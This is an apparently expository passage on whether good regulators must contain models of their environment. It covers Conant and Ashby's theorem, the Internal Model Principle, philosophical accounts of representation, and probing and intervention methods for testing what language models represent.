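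The regulator R may still choose at random between two actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity and remove it by always picking the same one. That leaves one action for each state of the system S, so R is a function of S.

This proves less than the title claims, because it shows that the simplest optimal regulators are models and not that every good regulator is. Conant and Ashby acknowledged the gap and called the exceptions unnecessarily complex. But as Thobani points out, a regulator without randomness may be harder to build than one with some. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a thermostat that reliably heated the room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would score very well. (Conant and Ashby may have thought that confining the outcome to a narrow range was the hard part, and that where to put the range was a matter of choice.)

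The definition of a model is the larger problem. In Thobani's example, a golfer putts on ground that slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. S is the location of the hole, R is the angle of the putter, which can be anything from 60 to 120 degrees, and Z is whether the ball goes in. Every angle works, so the simplest regulator always keeps the putter at the same one, say 63 degrees. A constant is a function of S, so the putter counts as a model of the hole's location under the definition. But its angle has no mutual information with the hole's location, so it would fail even SilasBarta's test.

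A regulator can also count as a model of S by copying S. If the job is to keep two dials in agreement while somebody turns the first, a rod that turns the second by the same angle does it perfectly. The rod's action equals S and is therefore a function of S. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that such a regulator doesn't have to reconstruct S, because the proof assumes that it receives S directly.

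### Regulators that measure the outcome

Kennaway objected in the comments on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* that an ordinary thermostat does not receive S. It measures only Z, the temperature of the room. He concluded that the theorem does not cover thermostats or any other controller that senses the variable it controls.

Conant and Ashby had considered this kind of regulation. A cow's brain contains a centre that makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. The cow also senses cold air at the skin, and if somebody blows ice-cold air past it, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby considered regulation by error inferior because the regulator can correct an error only after it occurs, so the entropy of Z can never reach zero. They still held that their theorem applied to both kinds.

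Others in the discussion defended applying the theorem to thermostats by drawing the system at successive moments, so that each outcome affects the next action. Kennaway replied that the new diagram still has no link from S to R at the same moment. He seems to be right, because the proof lets the regulator choose a separate action for each state of S, and a thermostat cannot do that when two states of the weather have so far produced the same temperature.

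One participant offered a better candidate, a robot that works out its position from how its wheels turn and never measures it directly. Kennaway answered that this robot controls its estimated position, which will drift from the real one if the wheels slip.

Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) allows the outcome to depend partly on chance. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) says the theorem has been proven only in limited settings and proposes a version that treats the regulator and its world as a single computer program.

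### The Internal Model Principle

From the 1970s, control theorists developed a more rigorous family of results, known as the Internal Model Principle, which does cover feedback. The cruise control shows the problem these results address. Its rule, output = c × (r − p), produces no output without an error, so the car can never hold exactly the right speed on a hill. With k = 1 and c = 0.5, on a hill that would slow the car by 2 km/h every second, the speed settles 4 km/h too low, because only an error of that size produces the output of 2 needed to cancel the slowing.

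Engineers commonly solve this by adding a stored value m, which rises while the car is too slow and falls while it is too fast:

output = c × (r − p) + m

On the same hill, m rises until it reaches 2. The error is then zero, and m stays at 2 as long as the slope doesn't change. A steeper hill would produce a larger m. The controller thus has an internal quantity that settles at a different value for each slope.

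The Internal Model Principle generalizes this. Thobani sets out the 2018 version by the control theorist W. M. Wonham, in which the system has three parts: the controller, the plant (here the car), and the exosystem, the source of disturbances (here the hill). The theorem makes four assumptions.

1. The states of the controller and the plant are functions of the state of the exosystem.
2. While regulation is perfect, the sequence of controller states is enough to determine the exosystem's initial state.
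3. The whole system eventually settles in a set of good states.
4. In a good state, the controller receives no error signal, so its next state depends only on its present one.

The controller counts as an internal model if it follows its own rule in this way and the mapping from exosystem states to controller states is injective, meaning different exosystem states always go with different controller states. The third and fourth assumptions directly imply that the controller has its own rule.

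The mapping must be injective. Suppose two slopes went with the same controller state. Each state depends only on the one before, so the controller would go through the same sequence of states on both slopes. Nobody could then tell from the sequence which slope the car was on, which contradicts the second assumption. Most of the theorem's conclusion is already contained in that assumption, under which the controller's whole history identifies the disturbance. The theorem adds that each of its states does too.

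This definition is stronger than Conant and Ashby's. A putter fixed at 63 degrees fails it if the hole can be in more than one place. If the disturbance rises and falls in a regular cycle, the controller has to go through a matching cycle without any error signal to drive it.

### The bicycle and the rock

Thobani argues that the definition is still too weak, and his counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The ground under the front wheel is the exosystem, the frame is the plant, and the spring is the controller. The state of the ground consists of its height H and the change ΔH to the next height. The state of the spring consists of its length L and the change ΔL. Thobani stipulates that the ground follows a rule:

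H(t + 1) = H(t) + ΔH(t)

ΔH(t + 1) = ΔH(t)/2 if |ΔH(t)| ≥ 0.1, and 0 otherwise

For example, if the ground starts at height 0 with a change of 0.8, its heights are 0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.55, and it stays level from then on. The system is in a good state whenever the frame is level, which happens exactly when the ground is level.

The spring satisfies every assumption. The height of the ground determines the force on the spring, the force determines its length, and each height gives a different length. The states of the spring and the frame are therefore functions of the state of the ground, and anyone who knew the spring's successive lengths could work out where the ground started. The error signal is the change in force on the spring. The ground eventually becomes level, so the error becomes zero and regulation becomes perfect.

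The spring also meets both parts of the definition of a model. Different states of the ground go with different states of the spring. Since the ground follows a rule and the spring tracks the ground, the spring's states follow a rule too.

Yet Thobani thinks it would be strange to call the spring a model of the terrain. The bicycle doesn't use the match between spring and ground to predict anything, because the match is a by-product of the ground pushing on the spring. A person who knew how the spring's length depends on the ground's height could use the spring to measure the current height, but could not run the spring by itself to predict the height of the ground ahead.

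This is a somewhat artificial example of regulation, since the frame becomes level because the ground does, whatever the spring contributes, but Thobani only needs an object that meets the definition. If the cruise control's error signal is disconnected once the speed is right, the stored value m stays where it is and still matches a constant slope. By contrast, if somebody lifts the wheel off the ground, the spring extends and no longer matches anything. One could therefore exclude the spring by requiring that the exosystem have no effect on the controller while regulation is perfect.

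Thobani answers that researchers who cite the principle to show that brains need models do not usually check whether this stronger requirement holds. The more serious problem is that even a rock can meet the stronger requirement.

The rock lies on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws it far up the beach, and a low one drags it down to the seabed. The rock then stays where it is, but it contains a clock, such as a reliable pattern of radioactive emissions, that is in a different state at every moment. The rock's location shows whether the first wave was high or low, and its clock shows the time, so together they determine the height of the present wave. We can give one label to all the rock's states that occur with a high wave and another to all those that occur with a low wave. The labelled states then follow the waves exactly, although the sea no longer affects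 the rock. Chalmers used the same combination of a clock and a dial against his own early definition of implementation. Here the rock's location is the dial, and the first wave sets it.

Thobani considers whether someone could use the rock to predict the waves. To do so, they would have to recognize which group a state belongs to without looking at the sea. The clock has infinitely many states, so a list of them would be infinitely long, and the states in a group need not have anything else in common.

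This depends on the clock being hard to read. If it showed a number, starting from 0, somebody could predict the waves quite well with a short rule: the wave is high if the number is even and the rock is on the beach, or if the number is odd and the rock is on the seabed. But the rule contains the alternation, and the rock supplies only the time and one bit recording how the sequence began. What the mapping contributes therefore still counts against the rock as a model of how waves behave.

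Thobani proposes that a genuine model must make predictions about its target that an agent can use, and that the mapping between model and target must help explain the agent's success. The agent may be a controller or a person, so whether something is a model depends partly on who or what uses it. He adds that a model may also have to run without constant input from its target, but thinks limited independence could be enough. The cruise control's stored value meets these standards better than the spring does, because it helps hold the right speed and amounts to a prediction that the slope will stay the same. Some researchers would reject the proposal. On one enactivist reading of Conant and Ashby, the model is the controller's behaviour over time, including its actions, and need not represent anything. Thobani replies that these researchers need some other way to exclude the trivial cases.

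### Storing data for a later task

Wentworth's repair of the Good Regulator Theorem changes the regulator's problem. In his first step, the regulator receives data X instead of S itself, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. If two values of X give the same posterior over S, each action has the same expected payoff in both cases, so responding to them differently cannot raise the expected payoff. The simplest optimal regulator's action is therefore a function of the posterior. But this shows only that the regulator behaves as if it calculated the posterior and then discarded the data, and a table that went directly from X to an action could behave identically.

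The second step adds a delay. The regulator receives X, stores some result M, and loses access to X. It then receives Y, which specifies its task, and has to choose R from M and Y alone. The payoff depends on R, S and Y, but on X only through S. Wentworth proves that if the tasks are varied enough and M contains no more information than an optimal regulator needs, M is equivalent to the posterior over S. To keep the proof simple, he assumes there is only one best way to act.

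1. Call the list of best actions, one for each task, a strategy. The data matter only for what they indicate about S, so values of X that give the same posterior also give the same strategy.
2. The tasks are varied enough if, for any two different posteriors, at least one task has different best actions. Different posteriors then give different strategies.
3. When the regulator acts, it has only M and Y. Two values of X that produced the same M would therefore lead to the same strategy. Since different posteriors require different strategies, they also require different values of M.
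4. Two values of X with the same posterior require the same strategy, so the regulator gains nothing by storing different values of M for them. A minimal M doesn't distinguish them.

So M is the same for two values of X exactly when the posterior is the same.

Suppose S consists of two independent fair bits, A and B, and X is a slip of paper that gives both bits in either blue or black ink. There are eight possible slips but only four posteriors over S, because the ink colour is independent of A and B. Later, somebody asks for either A or B, and the regulator scores a point for the right answer. It has to store both bits, because either could be asked for, but it doesn't need to store the ink colour. A minimal M therefore has four values, one for each posterior.

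If the question is always about A, M needs only two values. A slip with A = 1 and B = 0 and a slip with A = 1 and B = 1 lead to different posteriors over S, but the best answer is the same for both, so the regulator can store the same M. It then has a posterior over A and no information about B.

With noisy data, even both questions together are not varied enough. If one slip makes it 90 per cent probable that A is 1 and another makes it 70 per cent probable, the best answer is 1 in either case. A bet that wins 1 point when A is 1 and loses 4 when A is 0 can distinguish the slips, because it is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points on average after the first and 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 after the second. Questions about single bits also cannot distinguish a blank slip from one showing only that A and B are equal. Either way, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the difference matters only for a task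 that involves both bits, such as a bet on whether they match.

Wentworth gives four conditions for the theorem. The regulator has to make optimal decisions. Information has to arrive at different times, so the regulator must keep some of it. Storage has to be scarce enough that M is as small as possible. The later information has to select among enough different tasks.

Real systems break all of these conditions to some extent. A thermostat acts on each reading at once and has nothing to store. A frog that does little about small moving objects except snap at them has too few tasks. A computer with plenty of storage could keep every slip, including the colour of the ink. Its records would still determine the posterior, because the first three steps of the proof do not depend on any pressure to store less. But without that pressure, any complete copy of the data, such as a photograph of the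 slips, would pass too, since it also determines the posterior.

No animal or trained network makes optimal decisions every time, and the proof does not show how much of the posterior a nearly optimal regulator must store, which may be much less than all of it. If somebody asks for B only once in a thousand times, a regulator that stores only A and guesses when asked for B will still be right 99.95 per cent of the time. One commenter on Wentworth's post was impressed that one could prove, given plausible conditions, that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. Such training probably brings a network closer to having enough tasks, but a network can score well on average and still have large gaps in its model where the tasks are rare or unimportant.

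The theorem also does not determine how M encodes the posterior. The four values in the example could be any four marks, with no separate parts for A and B, so the theorem guarantees no structural detail. M does not have to contain the probabilities either. Suppose a slip gives only A and is right 90 per cent of the time. M needs two values, and would need the same two if the slip were right only 60 per cent of the time. The slips' reliability matters only later, when the regulator accepts or refuses a bet. The posterior therefore belongs to the regulator as a whole, including the rule by which it acts on M.

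### Linear and Bayesian controllers

One participant in the thermostat discussion argued that in problems where the system is linear, the noise is normally distributed, and the penalty for an error is proportional to its square, a much simpler device can be equivalent to a controller that calculates posteriors. Control theorists can calculate the best possible controller for such problems, and it is linear.

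Suppose that a room's temperature changes once a minute by whatever amount the heating system adds or removes, plus a random disturbance with variance 3.2. A thermometer measures the temperature with a noise variance of 1. The aim is to keep the average squared deviation from the set temperature r as small as possible, and the cost of heating doesn't matter. With these variances, a Bayesian controller that starts with an estimate of r and a variance of 4 gives every reading a weight of 0.8, like the Kalman filter described earlier. When the thermometer reads p, its new estimate is r + 0.8 × (p − r), and the best action is to cancel the estimated deviation. This brings the expected temperature back to r, so the controller returns to the state it started in before each reading and never has to remember anything. Its entire behaviour is

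output = 0.8 × (r − p)

This is the original cruise control's rule, with c = 0.8. No controller could do better on this problem, however elaborate its calculations.

The participant concluded that the linear controller, together with the system it controls, already does all the information processing that could affect a Bayesian controller's output. The controlled system has to be included because the device in the example stores no record of past readings, and their effects persist only in the room's temperature. In other problems the linear controller does have some internal state, and the Bayesian controller could take over from it at any moment without any further record of the past.

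If the thermometer became noisier, neither controller would adjust. As the participant pointed out, a Bayesian controller that is optimal for this problem assigns zero probability to such a change. But an engineer who knew about the change could correct the noise variance in the Bayesian controller, which would then recalculate the weight. The simple device has no variable for the noise, so the engineer would have to work out the new constant and install it. The two controllers behave the same way but have different parts, like the counter and the complete table of votes. The simple device can fairly be said to act on the same estimate as the Bayesian one, but this doesn't show that it contains the assumptions that make the estimate right.

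### Models that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that many interpretations can fit the same device. In 2021, Virgo and colleagues defined when an observer can interpret a device as performing Bayesian inference. The observer specifies how a hidden variable changes and how it affects the device's inputs, and assigns each state of the device a probability distribution over that variable. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the device from one state to another, the new state's distribution is the posterior that Bayes' theorem gives for that input. For example, a device that moves its estimate four fifths of the way to each reading can be consistently interpreted with variances of 4 and 1, or with variances of 40 and 10.

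The 2025 theorem replaces probabilities with sets of possibilities. Let m be the state of the device and w the state of its environment. At each step, the device takes an action a that depends on m. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reading o, and the device moves to a new state m′ that depends on m and o. A belief map B assigns to each m a set of environment states, which are the ones the observer interprets the device as considering possible. It is consistent if, for every m and every o,

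update(B(m), a, o) ⊆ B(m′)

The left side is the set of states the environment could now be in if it started in a state in B(m), the device took action a, and the reading was o. The symbol ⊆ means that all of these states also belong to B(m′). B(m′) may also include other states, so the device can forget, but B(m′) must not exclude any state that is still possible.

To define regulation, the observer chooses a good set of pairs (m, w), such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The device is a good regulator if the good set contains a nonempty "regulating set", which is a set of pairs that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. In the theorem's construction, B(m) contains every environment state that is paired with m in the regulating set. The resulting beliefs B are consistent, and every state in B(m) forms a good pair with m. Conversely, if B is consistent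 and every state in each B(m) forms a good pair with m, then the pairs (m, w) with w in B(m) form a regulating set, provided that there are any. The proof is short because "the pair stays in the set" and "the new environment state belongs to B(m′)" are the same statement in different notation.

A simplified thermostat shows how this works. Suppose the room warms by 1 degree per step when the heating is on and cools by 1 degree when it is off. After each step, the thermostat switches to "on" if the room is at 20 degrees or below and to "off" if it is at 21 or above. If the thermostat starts "on" with the room at 20, the room warms to 21 and the thermostat switches off, then the room cools to 20 and the thermostat switches on again. The pairs ("on", 20) and ("off", 21) therefore form a regulating set. The observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 and "off" as the belief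 that it is at 21, and these beliefs change correctly as the temperature changes.

The theorem needs no assumptions beyond the definition of regulation, and it does not require the device to observe its whole environment. A related 2025 result by Baltieri and colleagues about the Internal Model Principle does require the controller to observe the plant fully. The good set may also concern the device's own state. An animal that keeps its body temperature within a suitable range is a good regulator, and the model the theorem attributes to it is still a model of its environment.

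The theorem is so general because its conclusion can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. If the door and its surroundings stay within some acceptable set of states, the observer can interpret the doorstop as believing that they are in that set. This belief remains correct at every step, however complicated the environment is, but it never changes in response to what happens to the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues eliminate suspects. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice to begin designing a regulator by building a model.

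Thobani responds to trivial cases in nearly the opposite way. He wants to strengthen the definition until it excludes them, whereas Virgo and colleagues count every good regulator as having a model and leave open how substantial any particular model is.

### How much the observer can choose

On this account, a model is part of an interpretation that an observer chooses, not a property of the device alone. The observer decides where the device ends and its environment begins, what counts as a good state, and which regulating set to use. For a good range of 19 to 25 degrees, the thermostat's largest regulating set pairs "on" with every temperature from 19 to 24 and "off" with every temperature from 20 to 25. An observer who uses this set attributes much vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat in the same room, and those beliefs are equally consistent.

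But the observer cannot attribute any belief they like. If "on" meant that the room was at 21 and "off" that it was at 20, the interpretation would fail. After one step with the heating on, the room would have to be at 22, but the thermostat would be "off", which means 20. Virgo and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, even though the interpretation is the observer's. Their theorem also applies to imagined environments. If a device would regulate an imagined environment, it can be consistently interpreted as having a model of that environment.

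Requiring consistency rules out wrong beliefs more effectively than it rules out empty ones. An observer can always interpret a device as believing that every state of its environment is possible, and no sequence of events will contradict that belief. Virgo and colleagues suggest comparing all possible choices of device, goal and regulating set, or finding a numerical measure that ranks them. One such measure could be how much the beliefs depend on the device's state, which would be zero for the doorstop.

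Testing a device on many tasks also reduces the observer's freedom. An observer can find the probability Wentworth's regulator assigns to A = 1 by offering it bets at different odds and noting where it begins to refuse them. With only one kind of bet, many posteriors would fit its behaviour. Virgo and colleagues hope their theory will help provide a foundation for such work in machine learning, and cite Richens and colleagues (2025), who extract world models from agents trained on several tasks. A model found this way is much less arbitrary than one attributed to a doorstop, though it may still be a summary of what the agent would do rather than a separate part of the agent.

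A measure of how much beliefs vary would not exclude Thobani's rock. An observer can interpret each of the rock's states as the belief that the present wave is high or that it is low, and these beliefs are consistent and change with every wave. Virgo and colleagues expect nontrivial models where a system is "intertwined" with its environment through complex feedback, as the detective is, but they leave the precise meaning of this to later work. The rock would presumably not qualify, because it and the sea no longer affect each other after the first wave. The thermostat would come somewhat closer, because its actions change the temperature it then measures.

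## Whether the signal must be used, and whether it can be wrong

Thobani's rock matches every wave, but nothing on the beach happens because of the match. A tree trunk is a more familiar example. In a dry region, a tree grows a narrow ring in a dry year and a wide ring in a wet one, so an old trunk carries information about a century of rainfall, with the years in order, but the tree doesn't use this information. Likewise, a computer that logs a room's temperature every minute makes no use of the readings if no person or program ever opens the log file.

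There is a good argument that the trunk and the file are still models, as SilasBarta's view of the discarded aircraft simulation implies. A climatologist who fells the tree can work out from its rings that a certain year was dry. Looking at the rings doesn't change them, so if they model the rainfall after being examined, they must have modelled it before.

The reply is that the rings were a model only for somebody like her, who knows that narrow rings go with dry years. This fits Thobani's proposal that some agent must be able to use a model's predictions. Both sides could accept that an object can serve as a model if a reader could learn about the target from it, and the trunk easily meets that condition. But the thermostat dispute was about whether a system has a model, which seems to depend on what the system's own parts do with the signal. The rings help hold the tree up, but they would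 do that about as well if the wide and narrow rings had grown in a different order.

### Relays and models

Philosophers usually discuss this question in terms of representations, meaning internal states that are about something. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, complained that philosophers had worked hard on what these states are about but had neglected how a physical state comes to function as a representation. A theory that posits representations has to explain how each one serves as a representation in the physical process, a task he called the job description challenge.

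Ramsey thinks that receptors do not meet the challenge. These are states that reliably respond to some condition and then cause something else. He calls them relay circuits and argues that we could usually drop all talk of information without explaining any less. For example, we can explain how the bending of the thermostat's strip turns on the heating without mentioning that its curvature stands for the temperature.

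By contrast, he accepts states that are part of a model or simulation the system uses to solve a problem. The Smith predictor's simulated output is such a state, since we cannot explain why the controller works without mentioning that this output stands in for the real one.

Ramsey illustrates the contrast with imaginary cars on an S-shaped track. One has a rod that turns the steering wheel away from whatever pushes the rod inwards. Another has a rudder that moves along a groove inside the car and steers the front wheels. If the groove has the same shape as the track, the second car gets round without sensing the walls. On a track of a different shape, it would crash even if every part worked, and an explanation of the crash would have to mention the mismatch between the groove and the track.

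Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, disputes the contrast because even a thermostat's strip has an order that matches the order of temperatures. *Representation Re-construed* instead defends receptors, on condition that scientists ascribe representations only to systems they regard as organisms. That may describe how scientists talk, but it makes the status of the frog's fibres depend partly on how we regard the frog. Ward (2026) suggests a different condition for states that direct behaviour: they must be separable from any particular behaviour, which would rule out a relay with one fixed effect.

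### What the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan starts from the part of the system that responds to the signal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), she holds that every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and that selection or learning has shaped the two to cooperate. For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. On her account, the splash means danger at that place and time, because that is what it had to correspond to in the past for diving to help beavers survive.

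Millikan also requires a systematic mapping. A splash at a different place corresponds to danger at that place. The honey bee's dance has a richer mapping, in which the length and direction of the dancer's run correspond to the distance and direction of nectar.

On Millikan's view, a signal must have an intended reader, but it doesn't have to be read on every occasion. The log file has a producer and an intended reader, so it can be a representation even if nobody opens it, just as a beaver's splash can be one when no other beaver is near. The tree's rings have neither a producer nor an intended reader, so they are not representations on this view.

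Millikan's account also gives a definite answer to the distality problem. The frog's signal means "frog food", rather than a retinal image or the light from a fly, because only the food nourishes the frog. The same reasoning applies to Dretske's magnetic bacteria, whose magnets normally lead them down to sediment with little oxygen. If a bar magnet held nearby draws them upwards and they die, the signal is wrong on her account, because the bacteria needed the lack of oxygen, not the magnetic field.

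Using the consumer's needs to decide what a signal means has some odd results. Paul Pietroski imagines the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a pleasant brain state in response to red. Every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, and the mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means roughly that there are no predators here, although the kimu may know nothing about predators. Another objection is that an infected fly wouldn't help a frog, so the frog's signal should mean "uninfected food". Millikan replies that the signal could mean this only if the frog's eye responded to something that carries information about infection. But in a pond where most flies are healthy, a small dark moving thing makes healthy food more likely, just as it makes food more likely.

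### Success, failure and the wrong estimate

A signal that is merely correlated with something cannot be wrong about it. If caterpillars strip a tree in a wet year and it grows a narrow ring, the correlation between ring width and rainfall is slightly weaker. There is a mistake only if a climatologist infers a drought from the ring.

Vervet monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard call, look up at an eagle call and look down at a snake call. The philosopher David Papineau argues in *Teleosemantics* that a call is true when the listeners' response suits the circumstances. On his account, a leopard call given near a snake is false, because the listeners run up a tree, which is the right response to a leopard rather than a snake.

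A robot that estimates its position shows this more exactly. Suppose its charger is 10 metres along a corridor. The robot counts wheel turns, each of which should move it half a metre, and stops at 20. Near the start, the wheels slip for four turns, so after 12 turns the robot's estimate is 6 metres but it has travelled only 4. It drives another 4 metres and stops two metres short of the charger. Driving 4 metres would have been right if the estimate had been true. If an engineer resets the count from 12 to 8 after the 12th turn, the robot drives another 6 metres and reaches the charger. A dead motor would also leave the robot short of the charger, but in that case changing the count would not help.

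One can still object that the count correctly recorded the wheels' turns, and so was never wrong. Shea (2018) answers this in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. On his account, a representation stands in an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation or a structural match, and internal processes use it to perform a task. The task must be an outcome that the system achieves in a range of circumstances and that a process such as selection or learning has stabilized. The signal's content is the relation that best explains how the system performs the task.

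Shea's test picks out the correlation whose strengthening most increases the system's success and whose weakening most decreases it. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on 10 per cent of trips and its counter misses a turn on 5 per cent, independently, and either fault ruins the trip. The robot then succeeds on 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent of trips. It would succeed on 90 per cent if the signal matched the turns of the wheels perfectly, and on every trip if the signal matched the robot's position perfectly. The test therefore favours the correlation with position, although the signal carries more information about the wheels.

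The same reasoning makes the room the target of the thermostat's strip, provided the task is to keep the room warm. If an observer says the task is to keep the strip warm, the target is the strip itself, and the thermostat's behaviour near a candle is consistent with either task. Shea's requirement that some process has stabilized the task is meant to settle such choices. This supports choosing the room, because people buy thermostats to heat rooms. So an ordinary thermostat can use its signal, and the signal can be wrong about the room, although the thermostat's model remains trivial.

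Shea points out two limits of the test. If the robot's motor also failed occasionally, a signal that matched "at this position and with a working motor" would do better, so he allows only natural properties. The test also cannot always settle what a signal stands for. In ALCOVE, a small network that sorts objects into two boxes, each unit of the middle layer responds to one particular object. Mistaking an object for another that belongs in the same box does no harm, so the test cannot show whether the unit stands for the object or for its category. Shea chooses the object, because that better explains the steps the network takes to sort. He assumes that such causal explanations are objective, and grants that if they depend on our interests, content does too.

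### Scrambling the correlation

One can also measure how much a system depends on a correlation by destroying the correlation. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, call "semantic" only the part of a system's information about its environment that causally helps the system to go on existing. They compare the system's actual future with its future after an intervention scrambles the correlation. The difference in viability after a given time is the value of the information. They define viability as the negative of the entropy of the system's states, so a system is more viable if it stays within a narrower range of states.

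Suppose an animal remembers which side of a pond has food, and its memory is right 90 per cent of the time. If it goes to the wrong side, it starves. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat being alive as one state and being dead as any of 1,024 equally likely states, which adds log₂(1,024) = 10 bits of entropy. If p is the probability of survival and H(p) is the entropy of whether the animal survives,

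entropy = H(p) + 10 × (1 − p)

When the animal's memory is intact, p is 0.9 and the entropy is 0.47 + 1 = 1.47 bits. Scrambling the memory so that it is unrelated to the food lowers p to 0.5 and raises the entropy to 1 + 5 = 6 bits. The information is therefore worth about 4.5 bits of viability, although the memory carries only 0.53 bits about the food. If the animal also remembers the food's colour, and scrambling that memory alone does not affect its survival, the information about colour does not count.

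This rules out many trivial cases. A rock lasts just as long after scrambling, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert find that hurricanes also have a low value of information. Thobani's rock matches the waves perfectly, but that match would score zero.

But the measure also counts some correlations that no part of the system uses. Suppose pale moths live on pale trees and dark moths on dark ones, and birds eat any moth that stands out. Scrambling which moths live on which trees would kill many moths, so a moth's colour carries valuable information about the bark. No part of the moth responds to its colour, however, and it would be odd to say the moth has a model of the tree. The measure is also an average over situations, so it does not by itself identify when the animal's memory is wrong.

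The measure also misses information that a system uses for something other than survival. For example, it would miss a person's knowledge of the rules of chess if forgetting them did not shorten the person's life. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow other definitions of viability, so one could replace survival with a score on a task. The result would be close to Shea's test, and would also apply to a trained network, which continues to exist even when its answers are wrong.

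### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns conditions for representation that many philosophers accept into experiments on networks that process language. She considers the activations at one layer, which later layers turn into an output. On her account, they represent a property of the inputs, such as whether a noun is singular, if they meet three criteria.

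1. Information: the activations carry information about the property, as a successful probe shows.
2. Use: the network uses that information for its task. If researchers reduce the information about the property and leave everything else in the activation as it was, the output should get worse in the way one would expect.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation can be wrong about the property. When the network fails because of such an error, changing the activation towards the true value should improve the output.

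The first criterion is easy to meet. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that if mental representation requires only carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world.

The words "in the way one would expect" matter for the second. Suppose a network continues "the man with the children" by giving "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If an intervention removes the information that the subject is singular, each should get about 50 per cent. If the network instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its performance may have fallen, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

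For the third criterion, Harding imagines that BERT, an early language network, misclassifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, she changes the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, which is the same kind of test as resetting the robot's count. If the network then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the result supports her explanation.

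Both interventions are difficult to carry out. Nobody knows how the later layers read a property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers and requires an intervention to work on every successful probe that resembles a way they might read it. Which probes qualify is an open problem. An intervention must also preserve other properties that the same activation may carry, such as the sentence's grammatical structure, but researchers can check only a finite number of these.

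*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which has similar conditions of accuracy and use, finds the third criterion redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. The robot's false count does explain where it stopped only together with the rule that it stops at 20. But correcting an activation can help show whether an error belongs to the probe or to the network, which the other two tests cannot do. If a probe is right on 95 per cent of inputs, and correcting the activation on one of the others also corrects the output, the error was probably the network's.

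### Removing and replacing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues had already tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes can read from its activations. They removed a property, such as part of speech, by training a linear probe for it, deleting the directions the probe relied on, and repeating this with new probes. They then passed what was left of the activations to the layer that predicts words and measured how the predictions changed. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random directions. They found that a probe's success in reading a property did not show that BERT used that property to predict words.

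This is good evidence that a successful probe doesn't prove the network uses the property, but a single result of this kind can mislead. If the predictions don't change, the network may still be using a non-linear trace that the linear probes missed. If they get worse, the deletion may also have removed a related property.

Replacing one value with another seems more informative, because researchers can predict the new output. They do this with interchange interventions, often replacing only the part of an activation that lies along certain directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the output can change as predicted even when the network normally computes it in another way.

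A network with three internal signals is enough to show how. Suppose the input is −1 or 1. The first signal copies the input, but nothing reads it. The second is always 0. The third also copies the input. The output is twice the second signal plus the third, so it normally equals the input. Now choose the direction made up of equal parts of the first two signals, and replace the activation's position along it with the position from the other input:

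input −1: signals (−1, 0, −1), output −1

input 1: signals (1, 0, 1), output 1

input −1 after the replacement: signals (0, 1, −1), output 2 × 1 − 1 = 1

The replacement adds 1 to each of the first two signals, raising their sum from −1 to 1. The output is now exactly right for the other input, although the third signal, which normally carries the input to the output, has not changed. The intervention used information in the first signal, which the network ignores, to switch on the second signal, which is normally idle. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant parallel pathway. The correct output might lead a researcher to conclude mistakenly that this direction carries the input to the output.

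Replacing the signals one at a time exposes the problem in this network. Replacing the first has no effect, and neither does replacing the second, which is 0 for both inputs, but replacing the third changes the output from −1 to 1. Makelov and colleagues do not think the method is unfit in general, and they examine what further evidence it needs. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that reasonable explanations can also count as illusions under the definition, and that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. The three-signal example shows that the problem can arise, and the disagreement is about how often it does and how to recognize it.

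### Information that is present but not used

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues test more directly whether readable information is also used, in a study from Anthropic on the company's own Claude networks. They compute a direction for each word in the network's vocabulary. Moving an activation along that direction makes the network more likely to produce the word, now or later, on average over a thousand texts. They can then measure how strongly an activation points in the directions for two words and swap the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

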